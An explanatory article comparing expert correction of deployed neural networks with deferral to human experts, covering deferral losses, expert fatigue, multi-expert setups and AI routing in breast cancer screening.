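# Expert correction of deployed neural networks compared with deferral to humans

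## What it means to correct a deployed model and what it means to defer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It runs data, such as the pixels of an X-ray, through layers of simple calculations to produce an output, such as the probability that a bone is fractured. A training program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on thousands or millions of past cases and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs mostly match the answers. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and a hospital or law firm uses the trained network, or *model*, on new cases. This period of use is called *deployment*.

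Designers can bring in a human expert to deal with a deployed model's mistakes in two broad ways. The expert can *correct* the model by changing an intermediate finding, supplying a missing fact, or giving rulings that the model learns from. Or the system can *defer*, passing the whole case to a person to decide. The choice matters most in high-stakes work, where a wrong answer can harm somebody's health or deprive them of their liberty or a legal right.

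"High-stakes" in this everyday sense differs from "high-risk", a legal category in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classes software that drafts judgments as high-risk. It excludes software that searches the evidence for a judge and builds a timeline from it, on the grounds that such software draws no conclusions. Yet someone could still lose a case because the search missed a decisive letter.

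### Why errors remain after training

Before release, developers test a medical model on cases held back from training, cases from a later period, or cases from another hospital. *Validation is not enough* (2026) accepts all three as sound ways to estimate how a model performs under conditions like those of the test. But clinical deployment rarely preserves those conditions.

The cases a model is used on can differ from the cases in its training data, which is called *distribution shift*. A model trained before 2020 to recognise pneumonia, for example, had no examples of COVID-19 pneumonia. According to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022), a model trained before vaccines existed to predict deaths from COVID-19 would badly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. Hospitals also introduced new diagnosis codes during the pandemic, and *An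 operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) reports that prediction models trained on the older codes got worse.

Failures can also be more mundane. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built. After someone changed the text description for a type of MRI series, the images stopped reaching the algorithm that processed them.

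Fresh training data or a repaired connection can fix errors like these, but not errors caused by a fact that never reaches the model. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. Her chest X-ray may look normal, and a model that receives only the image may be right to label it normal, but she may still need a CT scan. Psychologists call a related problem the "broken-leg cue", after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight but doesn't account for the leg he broke this morning. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, find the same kind of problem in the allocation of donor kidneys. A formula may sensibly take distance into account and still go wrong for a patient in Hawaii, because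 so few patients live that far from the donors.

### One X-ray, four arrangements

Suppose a woman with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray that shows a faint nodule behind her collarbone. The hospital's model first scores a list of findings (nodule, fluid, enlarged heart) and then computes a recommendation from the scores. It gives "nodule" a low score and recommends "no follow-up".

The radiologist may *override* the model by reading the film herself, disagreeing, and writing "suspected tumour, needs CT" in the report. Her decision stands, but the model's score for "nodule" stays low, its weights don't change, and the next patient with a similar nodule gets the same wrong recommendation. European law requires roughly this much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the AI Act's provision on human oversight as it stood in July 2026, the people who oversee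 a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it. The article doesn't require that their changes feed back into the model. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes assisting judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

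*Deferral* happens before any recommendation goes out. A routing rule estimates from the image whether a radiologist would do better than the model on this case. If so, the radiologist reads the whole film, and her reading is the result. The model receives nothing from her, and the next patient goes through the same rule. *Learning to defer* means training the model together with the rule. Deferral helps the woman with the nodule only if the rule sends her film to a radiologist, because no radiologist looks at the cases left with the model.

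In a *one-case correction*, the radiologist changes one of the model's findings or adds information, and the model recomputes its recommendation. For example, she might change "nodule" from absent to present, or enter that the patient has smoked for forty years, and the recommendation becomes "CT scan". Both contribute to the decision, since she supplies one finding and the model computes the recommendation from it and all the others. Depending on the system's design, the new recommendation either takes effect automatically or waits for her signature. The model's weights don't change, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next patient's X-ray. Changing a finding requires a model whose findings people can name, such as a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts those findings first and computes its answer from them.

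In a *lasting correction*, the system keeps the radiologist's ruling and uses it on later cases, for instance by retraining on it or consulting a memory of past rulings. The next patient with a faint shadow behind the collarbone may then get a different recommendation, and a better one if the ruling was right and fits her case. The original patient may gain nothing if the update comes months later. In legal document review the delay can be short, because *continuous active learning* retrains the model on reviewers' rulings during the review.

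Real workflows mix these. For four of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms, radiologists can accept an output, reject it or send it for rework, in which imaging specialists use separate software to fix the computer's outline of, say, a kidney. Rework is an override rather than a one-case correction, because the model computes nothing afterwards. For three algorithms, the team also keeps the corrected outlines as data for developing future models. Once someone trains a new model on those outlines, the fixes become a lasting correction.

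### From an expert's remark to a changed model

Much of the earlier research on expert feedback dealt with lasting correction, usually made through an engineer. The doctor or lawyer comments on the model, and the engineer works out what to change. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, drew up a taxonomy of these exchanges in which feedback comes at one of two levels. A radiologist who labels particular films gives *observation-level* feedback, and one who explains which region of a film matters gives *domain-level* feedback.

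Training searches an allowed set of weights, Θ, for the weights θ that minimise the total error over a dataset D, where a loss function L measures the error on each case. The engineer can therefore change three things. She can alter D by adding, removing or relabelling cases. She can alter L, typically by adding a penalty, so that the new loss is L + λR, where R measures how far the model departs from what the expert asked for and λ sets how much that departure counts. Or she can alter Θ by ruling out some models altogether.

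Engineers can often implement the same request through any of the three kinds of change. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The engineer can add or remove cases until the data show that pattern, penalise the model whenever it breaks the pattern, or search only among models that cannot break it. Combining two levels of feedback with three kinds of change gives the taxonomy six categories. All six update the model, so the taxonomy excludes one-case corrections, which leave the model unchanged.

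### Who is in charge

People often call all of these arrangements "human-in-the-loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that this label is wrong for many of the systems it is applied to. In a true human-in-the-loop system, the machine's output is the decision, and people guide or adjust it, as when users flag unsuitable videos to a recommendation system. In an *AI-in-the-loop* system, a person decides and the machine assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and the software warns about the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because relieving acute pain comes first, or may change it. She makes the decision either way, and the treatment would go ahead even without the software.

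Whether the machine or a person makes the decision affects what can go wrong and what to measure. When the machine decides, bad advice from people can corrupt it, so designers have to judge each adviser's credibility. When a person decides, errors also come from how she interprets the machine's output. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for a machine that decides. For one that assists, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to look at the whole process, including the effect on patients' health.

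By this test, either the person or the machine can be in charge in a system that allows overrides. A radiologist who reads every film and consults the model is in charge, with AI in her loop. Cohen and colleagues instead propose that the algorithm decide and a person review the decision only if somebody affected appeals. The person can still override the algorithm, but the machine is in charge until someone objects. Under deferral, who is in charge changes from case to case. With a one-case correction, it depends on whether a person must sign the recomputed recommendation.

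### What correction assumes

For an expert's correction to help, several things have to be true at once.

1. **An expert is available in time.** For a lasting correction, "in time" can mean before the next similar case.
2. **The expert notices the error.** People tend to over-rely on a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias, and the AI Act names it as something overseers must stay aware of.
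3. **The expert's input is more accurate than what it replaces.** Experts err, and they disagree with one another. Chen and colleagues point out that any method of merging conflicting feedback favours somebody's values.
4. **The expert can give the input in a form the model accepts.** Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer commenting on a model that predicts reoffending. "There are not enough people from this minority group in the data" is something an engineer can act on. "I have a general sense of what the model should not do" is not, at least until somebody draws it out with more specific questions.
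5. **The model's answer improves when it receives the input.** It may not. The model may give the corrected finding little weight, or another finding that is still wrong may outweigh it. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, separates errors that a limited change can repair from errors that no permitted change can reach.
6. **If the system keeps the input, it holds for later cases.** A ruling can be right for one patient and wrong as a lesson, or practice may change and make it out of date.

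An override needs to meet only the first three, a one-case correction the first five, and a lasting correction all six. Failing the sixth can do the most widespread harm, because a mistaken lasting correction can affect every similar patient, while a mistaken override harms only one. Zhu therefore argues that designers should care more about being able to reverse an update than about making it quickly. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends a record of each version, a named person's approval and a plan for going back.

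### What deferral assumes

With deferral, the radiologist does not have to spot the model's error, translate her view into the model's terms, or hope that the recomputed answer is better. But the system must be able to predict when she will do better than the model.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal rule for when to defer. Given x, everything the system can observe about a case (here the X-ray), the system compares the probability that the person will be right with the probability of the most likely answer. It defers if the person's probability is higher. For example, if "normal" is the most likely answer for films like this one, with a probability of 80%, the film should go to a radiologist if radiologists get 90% of such films right. If they get 70% right, the model should keep it. In this form, the rule treats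 all errors as equally bad and does not account for the radiologist's time.

An ideal model makes the best possible use of x, so a person can outperform it only by knowing something that x leaves out, such as how ill the patient looked when she walked in. But the routing rule also sees only x. It can learn that radiologists do better on average with certain kinds of film, but it can't detect that they would do better with this patient. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the rule can't achieve the precision it needs when the person relies on information hidden from the system. Actual models fall short of the ideal, so a radiologist may also do better just by reading the film more accurately, and that advantage is easier to predict from the image. Even then, the estimate can become outdated if the radiologist's accuracy changes after training. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026)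 addresses this problem.

Deferral also assumes that the person can do the whole task. That holds for a radiologist reading a chest film, but not for a lawyer who would have to read a million documents. Specialists can trace the arteries of the brain through a stack of scans, but the work is laborious. When the Mayo Clinic's algorithm for that job failed, they had to draw the outline from scratch, which took them much longer than correcting a draft.

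Deferral also requires enough people with enough hours, and counting hours may understate the need. Nash and colleagues worry that if software takes the normal X-rays, radiologists will face an unbroken run of difficult ones, tire faster, and lose their feel for what normal looks like. They were writing about automation, but a good deferral rule would sort the X-rays in much the same way.

### The case for each, and for neither

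The best argument for correction is that experts often know one thing the model lacks and can supply it without redoing the rest. Changing a single finding can take seconds. If the system keeps the change, one correction can serve every later patient with a similar case, whereas a type of case that the system defers takes the same expert time whenever it recurs. Corrections can also show developers what they left out. Cohen and colleagues make this point about appeals, in which the patient may raise a fact that nobody had thought to include.

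The case for deferral is strongest when no change to the model's findings would produce a sound answer for the patient, because further correction would only waste the radiologist's time. A person who takes over the whole case can phone the patient, order another view, or reject the question the model was built to answer, and it is clear afterwards who was responsible. Zhu proposes that systems estimate which errors a small correction could fix, ask the clinician only about those, and defer the rest. He criticizes existing deferral methods for routing cases by how likely the model is to be wrong while ignoring how easily someone could correct it.

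The first argument for full automation is that an expert may not be available. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to a machine's reading is a long wait. Software often works in minutes, at any hour, and does not tire. Adding a person also doesn't always improve a decision. Cohen and colleagues note that human judges are less consistent than algorithms and can let biased information influence their decisions. A hospital that reviews every output also loses much of the software's benefit.

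British radiation rules currently require a human to sign off each report, so fully automatic reporting is illegal in Britain. One product, from the company Oxipit, has European approval to report normal chest X-rays by itself. Nash and colleagues favour cautious adoption, but they point out that hospitals find reporting errors partly by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, which is impossible if no radiologist has read the X-ray. They suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software has passed as normal.

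## Image-labelling experiments in which models hand cases to people

Deferral can help only if the system hands over the right cases. Researchers mostly study how to choose those cases by using public collections of labelled images, where they already know every correct label and mistakes harm nobody. David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018 and showed that a system can become more accurate and fairer by accounting for a particular expert's strengths and biases. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the problem the mathematical form that most later work uses.

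### The deferral loss and the best rule

Suppose a model has to label an image, and a person is available to label it instead. Let r be 0 if the model answers and 1 if the system defers. Let w be 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the same for the person's label. The *deferral loss* for this image is

(1 − r) × w + r × (v + c)

A wrong answer from the model adds 1 to the loss. A deferred image always adds c, for the person's time, and adds a further 1 if the person gets it wrong. With c set at 0.10, ten consultations count as much as one wrong label.

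The ideal rule that Nalisnick and colleagues set out compares M, the probability of the most likely label, with E, the probability that the expert is right. The fee changes that comparison. If the model answers, the expected loss (the average over many similar images) is 1 − M. If the system defers, the expected loss is 1 − E + c. Deferring is better when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when

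E − c > M

If M is 0.70 and E is 0.85 for an image, the expected loss is 0.30 when the model answers. With a fee of 0.10, the expected loss from deferring is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the system should defer. With a fee of 0.20, it is 0.35, so the model should answer even though the person is more likely to be right. The two options are equal when the fee is 0.15, the difference between the two accuracies.

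The system uses either the model's answer or the person's and never combines them. A proof from research on emergency triage shows that this can waste information.

### How this differs from abstaining when unsure

In an older and simpler design, the model *abstains* whenever its confidence is low. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. She treats it as a special case of deferral, with a single expert and a constant penalty for every case handed over. If the penalty is 0.25, the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.75. This rule does not depend on how well the person would do on the image.

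Suppose the model's probability of being correct, M, is 0.70 on two photographs. One shows a rare breed of dog that the person knows well, so the person's probability of being correct, E, is 0.85. The other is so blurred that E is 0.60. A model that abstains when M is below 0.75 hands over both. With a penalty of 0.10 for deferring, the deferral rule hands over the dog photograph and keeps the blurred one, because 0.85 − 0.10 is greater than 0.70 and 0.60 − 0.10 is less. The rule can also hand over images on which the model is fairly confident. If M is 0.80 and E is 0.98, it defers because 0.98 − 0.10 is greater than 0.80.

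To apply the rule, the system must estimate both E and M for each image. It learns to estimate E from the expert's past answers, paired with the images and their correct labels.

### Training with a substitute loss

The deferral loss gives a training program almost no information about how to adjust a model's weights. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer, and therefore the number of mistakes, unchanged, but when an answer does flip, the loss jumps. For this reason, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call direct minimisation intractable for most kinds of model. Engineers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function that serves as a proxy for the deferral loss.

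Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories gets eleven outputs, which it converts into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss for one image is

−log(share of the correct label) − log(share of "defer")

where the second term counts only if the expert labelled the image correctly. Training therefore favours the correct label on every image, and favours "defer" on the images that the expert got right. In use, the system takes whichever option has the largest share.

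An appendix to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* derives the shares that minimise this loss. Each label's share equals its true probability divided by 1 + E, and the share of "defer" equals E divided by 1 + E. In the example with M at 0.70, E at 0.85 and no fee, the best label gets 0.70 / 1.85 = 0.38 and "defer" gets 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46. Both shares have the same denominator, so the larger one always belongs to the option more likely to be right. Researchers call a surrogate *consistent* if minimising its average value also minimises the average deferral loss.

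The guarantee of consistency, however, assumes a search over every possible function, and any real network can compute only some of them. Mao and colleagues therefore also want *realizable H-consistency*, where H is the set of functions that the chosen kind of network can compute. This property requires that if some function in H would make no errors when paired with the expert, minimising the surrogate within H leads to a function that makes none. Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that the surrogate from 2020 lacks this property. Mao and colleagues constructed a family of losses that has it even with several experts, and proved that one member is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

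Even both guarantees together do not ensure that training gets near the minimum. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) tested that loss, which has both guarantees, with simulated experts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The model labelled about 11% of the pictures correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. According to Montreuil and colleagues, this loss gives only a weak push towards acceptable answers when the network starts far from them.

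### Experts whose accuracy changes during a session

People can become less accurate as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule trained on a radiologist's average accuracy would send her too few cases at the start of such a morning and too many at the end.

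The paper's main experiment draws on CIFAR-10H, a record of the labels that 2,571 crowd workers gave to CIFAR-10's test images. Each worker labelled 200 pictures in sequence, and on average they were right 94.9% of the time. Eighteen of them got worse by more than ten percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. The researchers chose three of the eighteen:

- Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply.
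- Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch in the middle and then recovered.
- Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session and slipped in the second half.

Training requires an expert's answer for every training image, but the workers had labelled none of the 50,000. The researchers therefore smoothed each worker's record into an accuracy curve with 50 time steps and simulated an expert who followed the curve. If the curve was at 90% at step 20, the simulated expert had a 90% chance of labelling that step's image correctly, whatever the image showed. Deferring carried no penalty.

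The researchers compared a fixed deferral rule, trained without information about time, with two rules that take time into account. One has a separate "defer" output for each of the 50 steps. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from picture to picture, including whether the expert's last checked answer was right. These two rules performed about equally well. The table gives the percentage of pictures the whole system labelled correctly, first with simulated experts and then with the workers' own 200 answers replayed in order.

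| Worker | Simulated, fixed rule | Simulated, recurrent rule | Real answers, fixed rule | Real answers, recurrent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| 1004 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| 54 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 |

With real answers, the gains for workers 454 and 1004 are statistically significant. The gain for worker 54 could be chance.

The accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers used in the replay, which weakens the test. The system had in effect learned beforehand that worker 454 would lose concentration after about 120 pictures, but on another day that worker might tire after 60, or not at all. Most of the benefit also comes from knowing how the expert's accuracy changes over the session. When the researchers withheld all feedback about whether the expert had been right, the recurrent rule lost at most 0.36 points with simulated experts.

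They also tested cases where the simulated expert's accuracy departed from the learned pattern. When they lowered it by 15 points for five steps, the recurrent rule's advantage during the drop shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74 for worker 1004, and from 0.90 to 0.15 for worker 54. When they ran the simulated worker 54 for ten steps beyond the length of the training sessions, at an accuracy 10 points lower than at the end of the curve, the recurrent rule did 1.6 points worse than the fixed one.

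A second experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose accuracy declined over each day and partly recovered around lunch. When the researchers scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should defer. They therefore amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test. In that test, accounting for time improved the system's AUROC (a measure of how well it ranks X-rays with a finding above those without it) from 0.79 to 0.84. At realistic levels of fatigue, a deferral rule that ignores time might perform almost as well, although averages over many trainees could hide larger swings in individuals.

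### Adding experts can make the model worse

Most hospitals have more than one radiologist, so a model may have several experts to defer to. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding an expert often makes a system trained with the usual surrogate losses perform worse, even though in principle the system could ignore the extra expert.

The usual surrogate loss for several experts gives the network one "defer" output per expert and adds a term for each expert who labelled the image correctly. All the outputs must add up to 1. When the loss is minimised, each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose a picture is a cat with probability 0.70 and a dog with probability 0.20. With one expert whose accuracy is 0.85, "cat" gets a share of 0.38 and "dog" gets 0.11. With eight such experts, the denominator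 grows from 1.85 to 7.8, and the shares fall to 0.09 and 0.03. "Cat" is still ahead, so the surrogate remains consistent, but the gap has shrunk from 0.27 to 0.06, and a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong. This is a form of *underfitting*, in which a model fails to learn patterns in the data. Earlier research had found that penalising deferral can flatten the shares in a similar way with only one expert.

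Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called PiCCE, for "pick the confident and correct expert". For each training image, it adds a term only for whichever correct expert has the highest current score. The denominator then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are. The next table shows the system's error rate, in percent, with the smallest and largest panels of experts.

| Images | Experts | Panel size | Usual surrogate | PiCCE |
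|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | simulated | 4 → 20 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 42.1 → 41.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | simulated | 4 → 20 | 18.5 → 21.1 | 18.3 → 18.1 |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | real annotators | 2 → 8 | 15.2 → 16.7 | 15.2 → 13.4 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 2 real pathologists, the rest simulated | 2 → 8 | 1.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 |

The simulated experts on ImageNet specialised in dogs. Each was right 88% of the time on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed at everything else. The MiceBone result matters more for practice because eight professional annotators had labelled each of its microscope images. As the panel grew from two to eight under the usual surrogate, the share of images that the model kept fell from 61% to 44%. In a hospital, this would mean paying more radiologists to read more films and getting more errors. PiCCE reversed the trend on MiceBone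 but only weakened it on Chaoyang.

Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE creates a new problem, because when several experts are right about an image, training raises the score of one and lowers the scores of the others. An expert who starts slightly ahead therefore tends to stay ahead, and the system may never learn to use a specialist in rare cases. In an artificial test they built around such a specialist, PiCCE never chose her on cases that both she and another expert got right.

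Their own solution is to stop the labels and the experts from competing for shares. One group of outputs estimates the probability of each label, and a separate output for each expert estimates the probability that the expert is right. These are the M and E of the deferral rule, and they are learned together. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped, the system labelled 91.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 85.9% for PiCCE and 71.2% for the usual surrogate. A model with no experts reached 90.8%, so adding the experts under the usual surrogate lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points.

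The differences almost vanished when the answers came from real people. Montreuil and colleagues drew 5, 10 or 20 of the crowd workers' labels for each CIFAR-10H picture. Their method reached 96.2% accuracy, and the usual surrogate and PiCCE both came within a percentage point. The model alone scored 89%. The average worker was right 94.9% of the time, so asking one person about every picture could have produced most of the improvement over the model. The researchers also froze the image network and trained only its final layer, which probably limited the harm from underfitting.

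A further test used simulated experts on pictures of clothing and added fees for consulting them. As the fees increased, the share of pictures the model labelled without deferring rose from 77% to 94%, as expected under the deferral rule.

### When expert reviews queue up

In practice, the cost of one more deferral depends on how many cases are already waiting, and a fixed fee does not reflect this. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this with language models that answer mathematics and medical exam questions. Their experts are simulated and always right, so E is 1 and the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 1 minus the cost of deferring. That cost includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting the new question causes for itself and for later questions.

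In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a consultation, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives every round, the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions. According to the formulas, when the queue is empty, the system should defer the last question of a run if the language model has less than a 69% chance of being right. That threshold drops to 35% with four questions in the queue and to 9% with seven.

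The system also has to learn how accurate the model is while it runs. The language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The model's accuracy at each level of agreement is unknown at the start, and the system gets evidence about it only when an expert reviews a deferred question. If the model happens to be right in the first few reviews at some level, a system that relies on its averages may stop deferring at that level and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The system therefore defers more in the early rounds, although it still defers less when the queue is long.

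They ran the system on 100,000 questions at a time and measured the extra cost compared with a policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and the larger of the two main language models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers matched. A policy that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best version of the learning system. On the mathematics questions, where agreement tracked accuracy better, that policy did about as well as the basic version of the system.

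Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may make more when the queue is long. If so, E falls as the penalty for waiting rises, and the system should defer even less than these thresholds imply.

### Predicting one person's accuracy, case by case

The deferral rule depends on E, the probability that a given person labels a given image correctly. Most of the experiments make E much easier to learn than it would be in a clinic. The expert's accuracy depended only on the time step in the drift simulations, and the simulated dog specialists' accuracy depended only on the category. Real people make more mistakes on some images than on others of the same kind. Some of those images will also confuse the model, so there is less to gain from deferring them.

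Individual records are also short, since each CIFAR-10H worker labelled 200 pictures, or about 20 for each of the ten categories. If someone is right 85% of the time, an accuracy estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. In the worked example with a fee of 0.10, the decision to defer depended on a margin of 5 points. For that margin to be twice the standard error, the system would need about 200 of her answers on just that kind of image.

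MiceBone offers the best evidence that a system can learn whom to ask when the annotators are real people. The researchers trained on 5,697 images that all eight annotators had labelled and tested on another 1,543. With PiCCE, the error fell as they added annotators, so the system must have learned something useful about whom to ask. However, part of the improvement may have come from a better annotator joining the panel rather than from matching annotators to images. Records as complete as those of these eight annotators are rare even in research. The dataset's other 71 annotators had labelled only some of the images.

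A hospital could pool its radiologists' records and predict how well a typical radiologist would do. The CIFAR-10H test by Montreuil and colleagues came close to this, because each "expert" was a slot that different workers filled on different pictures. Pooling provides more data and still works when staff change, but it loses information about the individual strengths that Madras and colleagues set out to use.

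Somebody also has to determine whether each past answer was right. The image collections come with correct labels, but in breast cancer screening, where deferral is now in clinical use, it can take years to confirm that a mammogram was normal. Once the system is running, only the cases it defers add to the record. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* points out that a system that has almost stopped deferring to a tired expert cannot detect when she recovers, and suggests sending her an occasional case to check. It also warns that an employer could use a running log of her mistakes to monitor her, and recommends using such records only to decide which cases to defer.

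## Breast cancer screening and the choice of which mammograms people read

Breast screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Radiologists read the images and either clear the woman until the next round or *recall* her for further tests, which may include a biopsy. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two radiologists work independently, while in Britain and southern Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion. A third reader or a consensus meeting settles the difficult cases.

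*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings for each extra cancer they find. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep this up.

Screening is well suited to routing. Radiologists read large numbers of very similar images, and only five or six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most readings confirm that a woman is healthy. Screening programmes also eventually learn which women had cancer, because biopsies settle the recalled cases and cancer registries record *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round. Programmes can therefore check their radiologists' past decisions, and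 a model's scores on the same images, against these outcomes.

A routing system gives each mammogram a score and uses thresholds on the score to decide how many people will read it. If the score is low, the mammogram might go to one radiologist instead of two, or to nobody.

### CoDoC: learning from scores, decisions and outcomes

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic software as a finished product that they can't retrain, which rules out training the model and the deferral rule together. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a deferral rule that works with such products. They called it CoDoC, for "complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow", and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works as follows:

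1. The hospital collects past cases and records three things about each: the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. A program sorts the cases into four groups: cancers the clinicians caught, cancers they missed, healthy women they recalled, and healthy women they cleared. For each group it draws a smooth curve of how common each score is.
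3. From the four curves, it works out at each score whether the clinicians' decisions or the software's would give better results.
4. When a new mammogram arrives, the system defers if the score lies in a range where the clinicians did better. Otherwise the software's answer stands.

The comparison in the third step weighs specificity (how many healthy women the system clears) against *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom it recalls. The hospital chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 for the weight of sensitivity, and specificity gets 1 − λ. At scores where the software alone would clear the woman, the advantage of deferring is

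λ × (share of all cancers caught) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women recalled)

where both shares count only the clinicians' decisions at that score. Suppose a band of middling scores contains 5% of all cancers and 6% of all healthy women. The software would clear everyone in the band, while the clinicians caught cancers amounting to 3% of the total and recalled 1% of all healthy women. With λ at 0.5, the advantage is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 percentage point, so the system defers. At scores where the software would recall the woman, the sum runs the other way: deferring gains the healthy women the clinicians cleared and loses the cancers they missed.

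This is the deferral rule from the labelling experiments, except that the system estimates the clinicians' accuracy from the score alone and the two kinds of error can have different weights. How much each error counts also depends on how rare cancer is. The British test data described below had about 61 women without cancer for each woman with it, so a λ of 0.5 makes one missed cancer as bad as about 61 false alarms.

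Smoothing matters when cancers are scarce. Without it, many thresholds can do equally well on the past cases, with no basis for choosing between them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the methods with and without smoothing gave nearly identical results with large sets of past cases, but smoothing did better on an American set with few cancers.

A test of CoDoC used historical mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC with deferral to double reading had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1% at one setting, and 68.3% and 96.9% at another. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it deferred more of the mammograms from women over 70, for whom the software raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

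A second test used five commercial products on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka. All five outperformed the radiologists, and CoDoC improved three of them. For the two best products, the researchers tested whether any rule based on the score could have helped. Even with up to ten separate deferral ranges and a rule trained on the test cases, they gained almost nothing. The radiologists may have been right on some X-rays that these products got wrong, but the scores didn't show which ones.

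These results come from replaying past decisions, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the work "purely theoretical". The radiologists made those decisions while reading an ordinary mixture of mammograms. In practice, they would get only the mammograms that the software couldn't settle, and might read them differently.

### Two large studies in working clinics

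MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Software called Transpara scored the AI group's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

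CoDoC lets the software decide the cases with the highest and lowest scores and gives radiologists the ones in the middle. In MASAI, by contrast, the cases with the highest scores got the most human attention, because only a radiologist could recall a woman. The software determined whether a second person would read a mammogram, but it never decided a case.

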